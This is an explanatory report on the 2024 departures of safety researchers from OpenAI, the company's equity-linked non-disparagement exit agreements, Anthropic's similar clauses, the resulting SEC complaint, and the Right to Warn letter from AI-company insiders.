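# Safety-motivated departures and whistleblowing at OpenAI: what they changed

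## The departures of safety staff from OpenAI in 2024

More than a dozen OpenAI employees who studied the dangers of advanced AI resigned in 2024, and some said publicly that the company no longer gave those dangers enough attention. In May, reporters revealed that OpenAI had been telling departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. In June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the "Right to Warn" letter, asking for the freedom to speak about risks. OpenAI has since changed its rules, and lawmakers in California and Washington have taken up the issue. People still disagree about whether these events brought lasting protection for insiders and lasting transparency for the public, or only temporary pressure on OpenAI.

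### A nonprofit in charge of a company

In 2024 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a business. Its founders set up the nonprofit in 2015 to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would benefit all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. In 2019 it created a company under the nonprofit to raise capital, and capped what investors and employees could earn, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. OpenAI said that only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the business, and that only directors without one could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 but got no seat on the nonprofit's board in return, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University. On paper, a handful of directors could put the mission ahead of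 profit and dismiss the chief executive if they thought it necessary. OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, but the nonprofit still controls the business, according to *Built to benefit everyone* by the board's chair, Taylor (2025).

Some of OpenAI's safety staff worked on products already in use, for instance on stopping ChatGPT from helping people write malware. Others worked on making future systems safe, and most of the departures that drew attention were from this group. Their best-known team was Superalignment, which OpenAI launched in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend. Methods at the time relied on humans to judge a system's output, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that humans would not be able to supervise systems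 much smarter than themselves. The team gave itself four years to carry out its plan, which was to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, check it (partly by training misaligned models on purpose and seeing whether the tests caught them), and then have it work on the rest of the problem.

A smaller group, AGI Readiness, worked on policy. Its leader, Miles Brundage, advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company and the rest of the world could manage much more powerful AI. His teams had earlier started the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and led work on its first system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

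### The board's failed removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Directors Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo made the decision. Staff rebelled, Microsoft's chief executive stepped in to negotiate, and Altman returned to his job within days. Sutskever, who had told Altman of his dismissal, said he deeply regretted his part in it. He, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

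The announcement did not mention safety, and the fullest account of the directors' reasons came only in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman went to trial. Toner testified that there had been no single cause but "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying", and said he later signed the letter for Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. McCauley testified that the directors had real doubts about whether they could believe what Altman told them, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. The most direct link to safety came from Musk's lawyer, who contended that Altman had released a model,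 GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none.

Altman denied being dishonest. The jury did not have to choose between the two accounts because it found that Musk had sued too late, according to the headline of OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The testimony supports a narrower reading than the popular one, namely that the directors acted because they thought they could not oversee Altman, and that safety mattered because it was what they most needed to oversee.

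For staff who worried about AGI, the outcome probably mattered more than the motive. The board was supposed to be able to overrule the business, but it had tried and lost. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the AGI Readiness team, testified at the same trial that the new directors did not seem to have the same kind of safety experience as their predecessors.

### The exits of spring 2024

William Saunders, a safety researcher, left early in the year. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, listed the exit in mid-May without a reason. Daniel Kokotajlo followed in April. He had joined in 2022 as a governance researcher, working on how companies and governments should handle AGI, and his explanation was blunt: he had "lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that his colleague Cullen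 O'Keefe had recently quit the governance team too. (Leopold Aschenbrenner, of Superalignment, also went that spring, but OpenAI reportedly fired him for leaking information.)

Kokotajlo later gave a reporter a longer account, published in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). He said his doubts had begun before the board crisis and that the removal of the three safety-minded directors "sort of sealed the deal". Afterwards, it felt to him as though Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were consolidating power, though he said he could not see what went on behind the scenes. He also described a plan that he believed OpenAI had shared in 2022. AI companies would test for long-term risks and promise in advance what they would do if a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and governments would then base laws on those promises. In August 2024 OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047, a California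 bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. Kokotajlo called this "in some sense" a betrayal of the plan, and he and Saunders wrote to the bill's sponsor that the company's complaints did not seem to be in good faith.

Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May. Unlike Kokotajlo, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and he praised Altman and the other leaders by name. His stated reason for leaving was a project that meant a great deal to him personally, which turned out to be his own AI company. The 2023 memo makes it hard to take this statement as a full account of what he thought.

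Leike resigned within hours of Sutskever, at first saying only "I resigned". That Friday he wrote in a series of posts on X that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind", sometimes without the computing power it needed. Palazzolo's *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* summarizes his complaint as being that Superalignment had too few resources and too little say over the company's work, and that disagreements about this had reached a breaking point. His exit was the most damaging to OpenAI, because he had run the team the company cited as proof that it took safety seriously, and because reporters could check one part of his complaint.

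### The promised 20% of computing power

When OpenAI launched Superalignment, it promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, and it limits what AI researchers can try. Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that about six people who knew the team's work all said the team never got close to 20%.

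According to the sources, OpenAI divided up its compute every quarter, and Superalignment's regular share was far below the promised level. Between quarters, researchers could ask for extra capacity, called "flex" compute. They said that leadership routinely turned down the team's requests, that Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

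Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the promise meant, which one of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever settled. If the company had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, the pledge could have meant 20 units in each of the four years, or 20 units in total. The total could have been spread evenly, at 5 units a year, or OpenAI could have provided one or two units a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under that last reading, it had broken nothing by May 2024, only ten months in. OpenAI also pledged the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, on which it expected many teams to work, and not to the Superalignment team alone. These ambiguities make it impossible to establish a strict breach. The evidence for the refusals is stronger, since several people described them independently of Leike's posts and OpenAI, which could easily have published a figure,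 did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

Kahn's sources disagreed about the cause of the compute shortage. Five said access to compute got worse after the board crisis. Sutskever never came back to work after Altman's return, so the team lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its share. A sixth said the problem had been there from the start. If the sixth is right, the shortage reflects how OpenAI had treated the pledge all along more than a change of course after November 2023.

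OpenAI closed Superalignment in the same week that its leaders left. The company moved the team's remaining members, about 25 people, into its wider research organisation (Goldman, 2024). There is a respectable argument that safety researchers may have more effect on the models if they sit with the people building them than if they work in a separate unit. Holmes discusses this argument in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. But a team that has been dissolved into others no longer has a leader who can ask for compute on its behalf or complain publicly if the request is refused.

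Altman and Brockman thanked Leike in their reply and described their own approach, which emphasized rigorous testing of models under development much more than theories about future ones. The two sides disagreed about method as well as resources, because Leike and Sutskever had founded the team on the premise that human testing would stop working once models became much smarter than the testers.

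### Brundage and the AGI Readiness team

More people left over the summer. John Schulman, another cofounder, followed Leike to Anthropic, a rival started by former OpenAI leaders. On 25 September Murati resigned, along with McGrew and another research executive, Barret Zoph. Altman told staff the change was abrupt but amicable, according to Hetzner (2024) in *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI*.

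Miles Brundage announced his exit on 23 October, after more than six years at the company. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gave several reasons and declined to rank them. He wanted to publish on subjects that were hard to write about from inside OpenAI. He thought it reasonable for a company to place some limits on publication, but for him the constraints had "become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, and he had already told the executives and the board what he thought OpenAI's gaps were. His post was most widely quoted for saying that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He immediately added that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial, and that being unready now was different from being off track. He also advised most people who had the chance to work at OpenAI to take it.

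Press accounts made Brundage's break with OpenAI sound sharper. In *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Meyer (2024) wrote of increasingly restrictive limits on research and speculated that Brundage may have tired of losing parts of his job to more senior hires. Brundage did not immediately respond to questions. Meyer also reported that Altman had commented on a draft of Brundage's post and that OpenAI had offered funding, computing credits and early access to models for his later work. Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence.

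The AGI Readiness team closed when Brundage left. Its economists went to work under OpenAI's new chief economist, and the company moved the rest to other teams. Some of the projects went to a new Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI later disbanded too, as Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Campbell testified that the company let people look for other posts inside it, but she saw none where she could do the work she cared about, so she left. She reportedly also placed the end of Superalignment in late 2024, but reporting from May of that year shows that it had already closed by then.

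### How many left, and over what

The most frequently quoted figure comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that nearly half had left within several months, leaving about 16. This was one former employee's own count, made four months after he had left, and Goldman didn't publish a list of the 30 or the criteria for including them. She did name ten people who had left, including Sutskever and Leike, so the estimate is plausible. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its safety record, but didn't offer another number.

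The base of 30 must be narrow, because Superalignment alone had about 25 members in May, which leaves almost no room for the people who worked on the safety of existing products. But by the autumn, Hetzner was citing Kokotajlo for the claim that half of OpenAI's "AI safety staff" had left, and Meyer wrote of half its "safety-focused staff" without mentioning Kokotajlo. Neither version follows from what he said. His count also leaves out anyone OpenAI hired in the meantime, and some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar work.

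Kokotajlo thought that the people leaving were "individually giving up" and had not coordinated, but he said he could not speak for all of them. By their own accounts, Kokotajlo and Leike clearly left because they thought OpenAI was failing on safety. Saunders's letter about SB 1047 suggests that his reasons were similar. Brundage and Campbell left because they could no longer do their kind of safety work well at OpenAI, which is a milder criticism. According to Meyer, Schulman left to concentrate on safe AI elsewhere. Sutskever expressed confidence in the company. Suchir Balaji, a researcher who left in August, objected to the use of copyrighted material in training and had come to think that chatbots did more harm than good.

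Murati does not belong on the list. Meyer grouped her exit with others that were explicitly or likely related to safety, but neither he nor Hetzner quotes her as saying she left over safety. If Kahn's sources are right, she and McGrew had helped turn down the Superalignment team's requests.

Some critics attributed the whole dispute to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. One strand of the movement considers the risk that AI could destroy humanity one of the most important problems, and donors close to the movement have funded research on it. Goldman reported the critics' view that such funding had encouraged an excessive focus on AGI, and that groups with ties to the movement had backed SB 1047. Neither point links any particular person who left to the movement. Brundage mentioned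 in his post that he had once argued with effective altruists about the value of forecasting, so he knew some of them and disagreed with them on at least that point. The reporting on the exits of Kokotajlo, Saunders, Sutskever and Leike records no tie to the movement, and none of the four gave it as a reason for leaving. Prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought the fear of AGI was overblown, and on their view the loss of these teams would matter much less.

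### What staff stood to lose

The people who told Kahn about the missing compute would not give their names because they were afraid of losing their jobs, their vested equity, or both. Vested equity is a stake in the company that an employee has earned by working there for an agreed time. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, so even a small stake could be worth more than several years' salary.

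The fear about jobs was reasonable too. Employment in the United States is usually at-will, which means an employer may dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblowers, insiders who report wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organisation who can act on it, therefore need a specific law against retaliation. Retaliation means dismissal, demotion or other harm done to someone for raising a concern.

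Leike and Kokotajlo made their criticisms after resigning, when OpenAI could no longer fire them. It could still take away a departing employee's equity, and its exit papers at the time tied that equity to a promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign. Most of the others stayed silent, but given the threat to their equity, this is poor evidence that they had no complaint.

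## How OpenAI's exit agreements put earned equity at risk

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units (PPUs), which were claims on the company's future profits. Its contracts allowed it to take back this equity even after it had vested, although people who work at start-ups usually assume that vested equity is theirs to keep. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed these terms in two articles in May 2024, and the main documents are now public.

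### How the equity came to depend on a signature

Employees held units in a holding company, Aestas Management Company, which corresponded to units in a second company, Aestas, LLC. Under an agreement dated 10 April 2023, a quarter of the units vested on the first anniversary of the grant and the rest vested monthly over the next three years (Aestas, LLC, 2023). Leavers lost any unvested units, which is normal. Unusually, section 7.5(c) applied to vested units. Leavers had 60 days to sign a general release, which gave up legal claims against the company. If they did not sign, their units fell to zero, backdated to the day they left.

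The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". The section put a few limits on what the company could demand, but none concerned speech. For instance, a leaver would not have to give up claims about later events. Employees who accepted units therefore agreed to sign a release later, without knowing what else OpenAI would put in it.

When someone resigned, OpenAI sent a separation letter. The 2024 version said that departing employees with vested units had to sign a release "within 60 days in order to retain such Units", and cited their individual grant agreements as the source of the rule (OpenAI, 2024). But the release became void if the employee did not sign it within seven days. After that, the employee could use the rest of the 60 days only if OpenAI agreed to send the release again.

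Former employees who signed still could not easily sell their units. Holders needed the company's consent to transfer them, so in practice they had to wait for a tender offer, in which a private company arranges for current and former staff to sell their equity. Section 7.9 of the Aestas agreement let OpenAI decide when to hold one, at what price, and who could take part. OpenAI could also buy out a former employee at any time for cash at fair market value. A buyout was much milder than cancellation, but the former employee would miss any later rise in the price, and OpenAI's valuation roughly doubled between May and October 2024.

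The company could also force out a holder if it decided in good faith that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests, and could then cancel even vested units. Piper described this as a power over anyone whom OpenAI dismissed. The Aestas agreement is narrower than that because it limits the power to listed grounds, but "materially adverse" is loose enough that a public critic could reasonably worry about it.

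| What OpenAI could do | Document | Who signed for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel vested units if the leaver signed no release within 60 days | Aestas agreement, 2023 (and individual grant agreements) | Sam Altman, chief executive, signed the Aestas agreement |
| Demand the signature | Separation letter, 2024 | Diane Yoon, vice president of people, and Jason Kwon, general counsel |
| Forbid criticism, and forbid leavers to reveal the terms | General Release, 2024 | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
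| Take equity back from someone who signed and then broke the terms | General Release, 2024 | Brad Lightcap |
| Shut someone out of tender offers | Aestas agreement, 2023 | Sam Altman |

### What a leaver promised

In the General Release, OpenAI offered leavers nothing except the units they had already earned. In return, they waived every claim from their time at the company that the law let them waive, including claims for wrongful termination, retaliation and whistleblowing. In a non-disparagement clause, they also promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI, its officers, directors or investors. The clause had no end date and no exception for true statements. It covered only statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", so it might have allowed dry technical criticism, but anyone relying on that reading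 would have risked their equity.

Paragraph 10 required departing employees to keep the terms secret "now and forever". They could tell only a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their closest family, and were liable if any of those people talked. Someone who had promised not to criticise OpenAI couldn't explain their silence, because the promise was one of the secret terms. Even after an employee signed, paragraph 11 allowed OpenAI to recover the equity and its legal costs if it established that they had broken the secrecy, confidentiality or non-disparagement terms.

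The release made exceptions that let departing employees give information to any state or federal agency, obey court orders and exercise labour rights that the law does not let people sign away. They still could not tell reporters, academics or the public what they thought was wrong.

### Kokotajlo's choice

When Kokotajlo left in April without signing, his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, he told The New York Times. TIME later put it at about $2 million. Kokotajlo wrote on LessWrong that the units were hard to value but probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, counting the equity itself. If the equity was worth $1.7 million and made up 85% of the total, the family would have had about $300,000 without it.

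If he signed, he would keep the units but could lose them later by criticising the company, and he could not tell anyone about the arrangement. If he refused, he would lose the $1.7 million under OpenAI's documents. He would be free to criticise the company but not to reveal its secrets, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined. If he delayed, the first release would lapse after a week, and OpenAI was resisting other leavers' requests for one or two more weeks to find a lawyer. If he still had not signed by day 60, that would count as a refusal.

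He refused because he wanted to keep his "ability to criticize the company in the future". He added that he did not yet know what he wanted to say and was not sure the sacrifice was worth it.

He was ready to give up his equity, but it seems that he did not have to. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. The 60 days had not yet run out for anyone who left in April, so the fact that OpenAI did not cancel his units is weak evidence of what it would have done on day 60 if nobody had written about the agreements.

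### The Vox articles and Altman's signature

The first article, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), came out on 17 May, three days after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Piper had seen the exit agreement and reported its lifelong ban on criticism, its secrecy and its threat to vested equity. After publication, OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a change of policy. When asked whether it was, a spokesperson said only that the statement "reflects reality."

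Altman apologised the next day. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", said OpenAI had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He invited former employees who were worried about the agreements they had signed to contact him.

On 22 May Vox published Piper's second investigation, which drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. It reproduced the separation letter and reported emails in which OpenAI's representatives pressed people to sign. When one employee asked for two more weeks, OpenAI replied that not signing "could impact your equity". After another refused the first agreement and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead warned that he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Piper could not find out who had authorised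 that letter. The signature page of the April 2023 agreement had three signatures, all Altman's.

Altman's three signatures are all on one page, where he signed for the manager of Aestas, its members and its existing members. The clause about the release is on page 51 of the agreement, and a chief executive may well sign a document that long without reading all of it. Signing proves that he approved the power and could have known about it, which makes him responsible, but it doesn't show that he lied. OpenAI did not answer Piper's question about the contradiction.

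Kwon is harder to excuse because he had signed a short letter that contained the demand in plain words. In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, he acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019, said the team had caught it about a month earlier, and took the blame for how long it had lasted. If he was right about the timing, someone at OpenAI recognised the problem in April, but the company announced a change only after the first article. Altman and other executives answered staff questions about the contract at a meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

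### Why an unused threat can still silence people

OpenAI's main defence was that it had never cancelled anyone's vested units, and nobody has produced a case in which it did. But OpenAI had no need to cancel units if the threat was enough to make people sign, and Vox reported that most of the former employees gave in.

Even a small chance of losing the equity could deter someone from speaking out. If Kokotajlo had signed and then thought there was a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI would enforce the clause, speaking out would have carried an expected cost of $170,000, more than half of everything else his family owned. Most people would want to avoid that risk even if they thought the company was probably bluffing. The clause had no expiry date, so anyone who signed would have faced the same decision each time they considered speaking.

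Secrecy increased the pressure on departing employees. Knowing that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's units would have reassured them, but the people best placed to tell them were earlier leavers, who had promised not to discuss the terms. OpenAI could also make equity nearly worthless to its owner without cancelling it, at least while the company remained private, by excluding the owner from tender offers. Altman's statement that nobody had lost vested equity would have been true even if OpenAI had done this.

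How much criticism the agreements actually suppressed is unknown, partly because some leavers would have stayed silent anyway out of their duty of confidentiality.

### Whether the agreements would have held up in court

There is a good argument that the ban on criticism was not binding. In ordinary contract law, a promise is binding only if the other side gives something in return, and OpenAI was giving departing employees what they already owned. OpenAI could reply that the equity documents had always made the units conditional on a release, but those documents required a release of legal claims, not a lifelong ban on criticism. To require the ban, OpenAI would have had to rely on its right to an "acceptable" form of release, and it is doubtful that a court would have read that term so broadly. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back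 vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

This argument was of limited use to someone with a week to decide. No court had ruled on the agreements, and those who signed also agreed to take disputes to private arbitration, to pay half its cost, and in most cases to cover OpenAI's legal fees if they lost. If an arbitrator struck out one clause, the rest would remain in force. Even if the whole release had failed, OpenAI would have kept its control over tender offers, which came from the Aestas agreement. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that donors fund a lawsuit against OpenAI before compensating individuals, since a single ruling would help everyone who had signed. But OpenAI soon promised not to enforce the clause, which left little reason to bring the case.

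Companies also have a reason to use clauses that might fail in court. Chris Baker, a San Francisco lawyer who won a $27 million settlement for Google employees over confidentiality agreements, told The Washington Post (2024) that employers had learned leaks can cost far more than litigation, "so they are willing to take the risk".

### What OpenAI gave up and what it kept

OpenAI's memo of 23 May went to former employees and was shared with current ones. According to NBC Los Angeles (2024), which carried CNBC's report, the company made these commitments:

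- It had not cancelled any vested units and would not cancel them, whether or not the person had signed.
- It would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses that former employees had signed.
- It would not enforce their non-solicitation clauses either. These are terms that typically stop a leaver from recruiting former colleagues or approaching clients.

OpenAI also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, except where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. It did not say how many of these mutual agreements existed, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering "a majority of past employees".

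This concession went well beyond Altman's apology, which had left it to worried people to contact him, but the duty of confidentiality remained. In the General Release, departing employees promised never to disclose "proprietary information" without the written consent of the chief operating officer, and the definition covered policies, staffing, practices, contract provisions and even "philosophies". The agreements they had signed on joining also stayed in force, and under paragraph 19 a waiver of one term did not waive any other. After May 2024 a former employee could say that OpenAI was careless about safety, but could still be in breach for publishing the test result or compute figure that would prove it. In the Right to Warn letter in June, critics demanded a right to reveal such information.

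The reported terms of the memo did not restore the legal claims that people had signed away, and OpenAI kept its control over tender offers. When Piper asked about excluding former employees, a spokesperson said that they had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that the company did not expect this to change. This statement did not commit OpenAI to keeping the practice. It also addressed people who join competitors, although Piper had asked about people who refuse to sign.

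A more recent case suggests that public criticism no longer puts equity at risk as it once did. Andrew Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI in July 2026 and wrote on X the next morning that the leading AI companies were overvalued. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Ho held about $700,000 of OpenAI shares and could not legally sell them until some time after the company went public. The restriction worried him, but the article reports no threat from OpenAI over his posts. This is only one case, however, and Ho criticised the company's valuation rather than its safety record.

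### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024 whistleblowers from OpenAI filed a formal complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces the laws on selling shares and other investments. On 1 July their lawyers wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, asking for an investigation. The lawyers were writing on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

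The complaint rested on Rule 21F-17(a), which prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to report a possible securities violation to the SEC. An employer can violate the rule just by using a contract that discourages reporting. According to The Washington Post, the main allegations were that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, included non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC, and made staff waive the rewards that federal law offers to whistleblowers.

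The General Release supports the complaint's claim about rewards better than its claim about consent. It expressly allowed departing employees to give information to any federal agency, which weakens the consent claim for that document, though the complaint also covered employment agreements, which may have been more restrictive. But employees who signed the release gave up any "monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf, and any further recovery from OpenAI for taking part in an agency's investigation. The SEC pays its rewards itself, so OpenAI could argue that neither waiver affected them, but an ordinary reader might well conclude that they would get no reward for reporting.

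The SEC has punished similar wording. In May 2026 it fined Foot Locker $148,000 over 148 separation agreements that let former staff take part in SEC investigations but not receive an award for doing so, according to *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The firm noted that the fine was far below many earlier penalties. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan had paid $18 million for violating the same rule. At Foot Locker's rate of $1,000 an agreement, OpenAI would have paid only $1 million for a thousand departing employees.

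OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures (reports that employers cannot legally punish people for making), and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. It published a whistleblowing policy in October. Correcting its agreements would not necessarily have spared OpenAI from SEC sanctions. In 2015, in its first case under the rule, the SEC sanctioned the engineering company KBR even though KBR had agreed to correct its agreements.

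The Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August, after his staff had twice asked OpenAI for records. He gave the company until 15 August to provide copies of the revised agreements, the number of times employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations since 2023. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, had said in July that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. As of December 2026, no SEC penalty or finding against OpenAI over these agreements is publicly known.

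### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic also used secret non-disparagement clauses. In the summer of 2024, Neel Nanda, a researcher who had worked there for six months and left in mid-2022, confirmed that he had signed one. Anthropic had paid him cash to sign, and he had no equity to lose. He wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered turning the money down.

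Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied for the company on LessWrong. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied such clauses to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had been removing them since 1 June, that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

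McCandlish also said he regretted that some of the agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the word "unclear" seemed to him "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he knew of had explicitly forbidden people to mention the clause (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*). McCandlish answered that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered confidential agreements of this kind. Other commenters asked why Anthropic had said nothing in May, when the news about OpenAI broke. Anthropic began removing the clauses about two weeks after Piper's first article and explained itself publicly only after former employees and critics had raised the subject.

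Both companies imposed similar secrecy, but OpenAI put more pressure on people to sign. Those who refused its terms risked losing years of pay they had already earned, whereas refusing Anthropic's terms meant losing a severance payment not yet received. OpenAI also went further in undoing the clauses. It released most former employees from the ban on criticism altogether, while Anthropic's general promise covered only concerns about safety. Nanda asked for more, and Anthropic released him from both the ban on criticism and the secrecy requirement.

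Leaving Anthropic can still cost a lot. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He would have lost the equity even if he had said nothing, because he resigned before he had earned it.

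## The Right to Warn letter and the case for letting insiders speak

In its May 2024 memo, OpenAI freed most former employees to criticise the company but still required them to keep its information confidential. Twelve days later, on 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), asking to be allowed to warn outsiders about dangerous AI even if the evidence was confidential and the company had broken no law.

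### Who signed it

Eleven of the thirteen came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Seven gave their names and six signed anonymously.

| Employer and status | Signed by name | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | None | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Ziegler | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | Neel Nanda | None |
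| Google DeepMind, former | Ramana Kumar | None |

Kokotajlo said in a New York Times story (republished by the NZ Herald) that current OpenAI employees withheld their names because they feared retaliation. Nanda was the only person to sign by name while still working for one of the companies. In a post reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024), Nanda explained that he had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or at Anthropic, his previous employer, and wanted to make clear that the letter was not just about OpenAI. He still works at Google DeepMind, but he criticised nobody, so we can learn little from his case about how companies treat critics.

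Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed the letter. Kokotajlo and Ziegler organised it, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI insiders. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, approached Kokotajlo after the Vox articles and represented the group for free.

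### What they asked companies to promise

The signatories called on AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with equity or other benefits they have already earned.
2. It will give current and former staff an anonymous way to take concerns about risks to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Staff must be able to verify that the process is anonymous.
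3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise such concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories attached a condition to the promise about confidential information. They accepted that nobody should release such information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should raise concerns there first. Until then, they wrote, staff "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

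Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, explained how this might work at an imaginary company. An employee, Eve, reports a danger through the anonymous process, and company policy allows 30 days for a response. If none comes, she talks to a reporter, revealing as little confidential information as she can. If she had ignored the process and posted a rant containing intellectual property, she would have had no claim to protection. Saunders also thought the independent organisation should keep the secrets it was told, but be credible enough to announce that it had received confidential concerns and believed the company was behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue.

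The Right to Warn letter didn't specify who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. This matters because, under the letter's principles, employees should be free to go public until an adequate process existed. OpenAI had an internal hotline at the time but did not describe any route from it to an independent organisation, so by the letter's standard its staff were arguably free to go to the press straight away.

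### The argument, premise by premise

The signatories' reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. AI companies know things about their systems' abilities, and about how well their safeguards work, that outsiders do not.
2. They have weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public, and they have financial reasons not to volunteer it.
3. Employees could supply the information, but confidentiality agreements forbid them to.
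4. Ordinary whistleblower law does not help, because it concentrates on illegal acts and many of the feared risks are not illegal.
5. Companies should therefore promise not to silence or punish employees who warn of risks.

Companies almost certainly know more than they publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cited an index that scored 14 major developers on their openness in 2024. They averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about how they were reducing those risks. Low scores don't show that the missing information is alarming, but Saunders gave an example that was. He told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4 (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). OpenAI was publicly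 claiming to take security seriously, and an outsider would have had no way to check.

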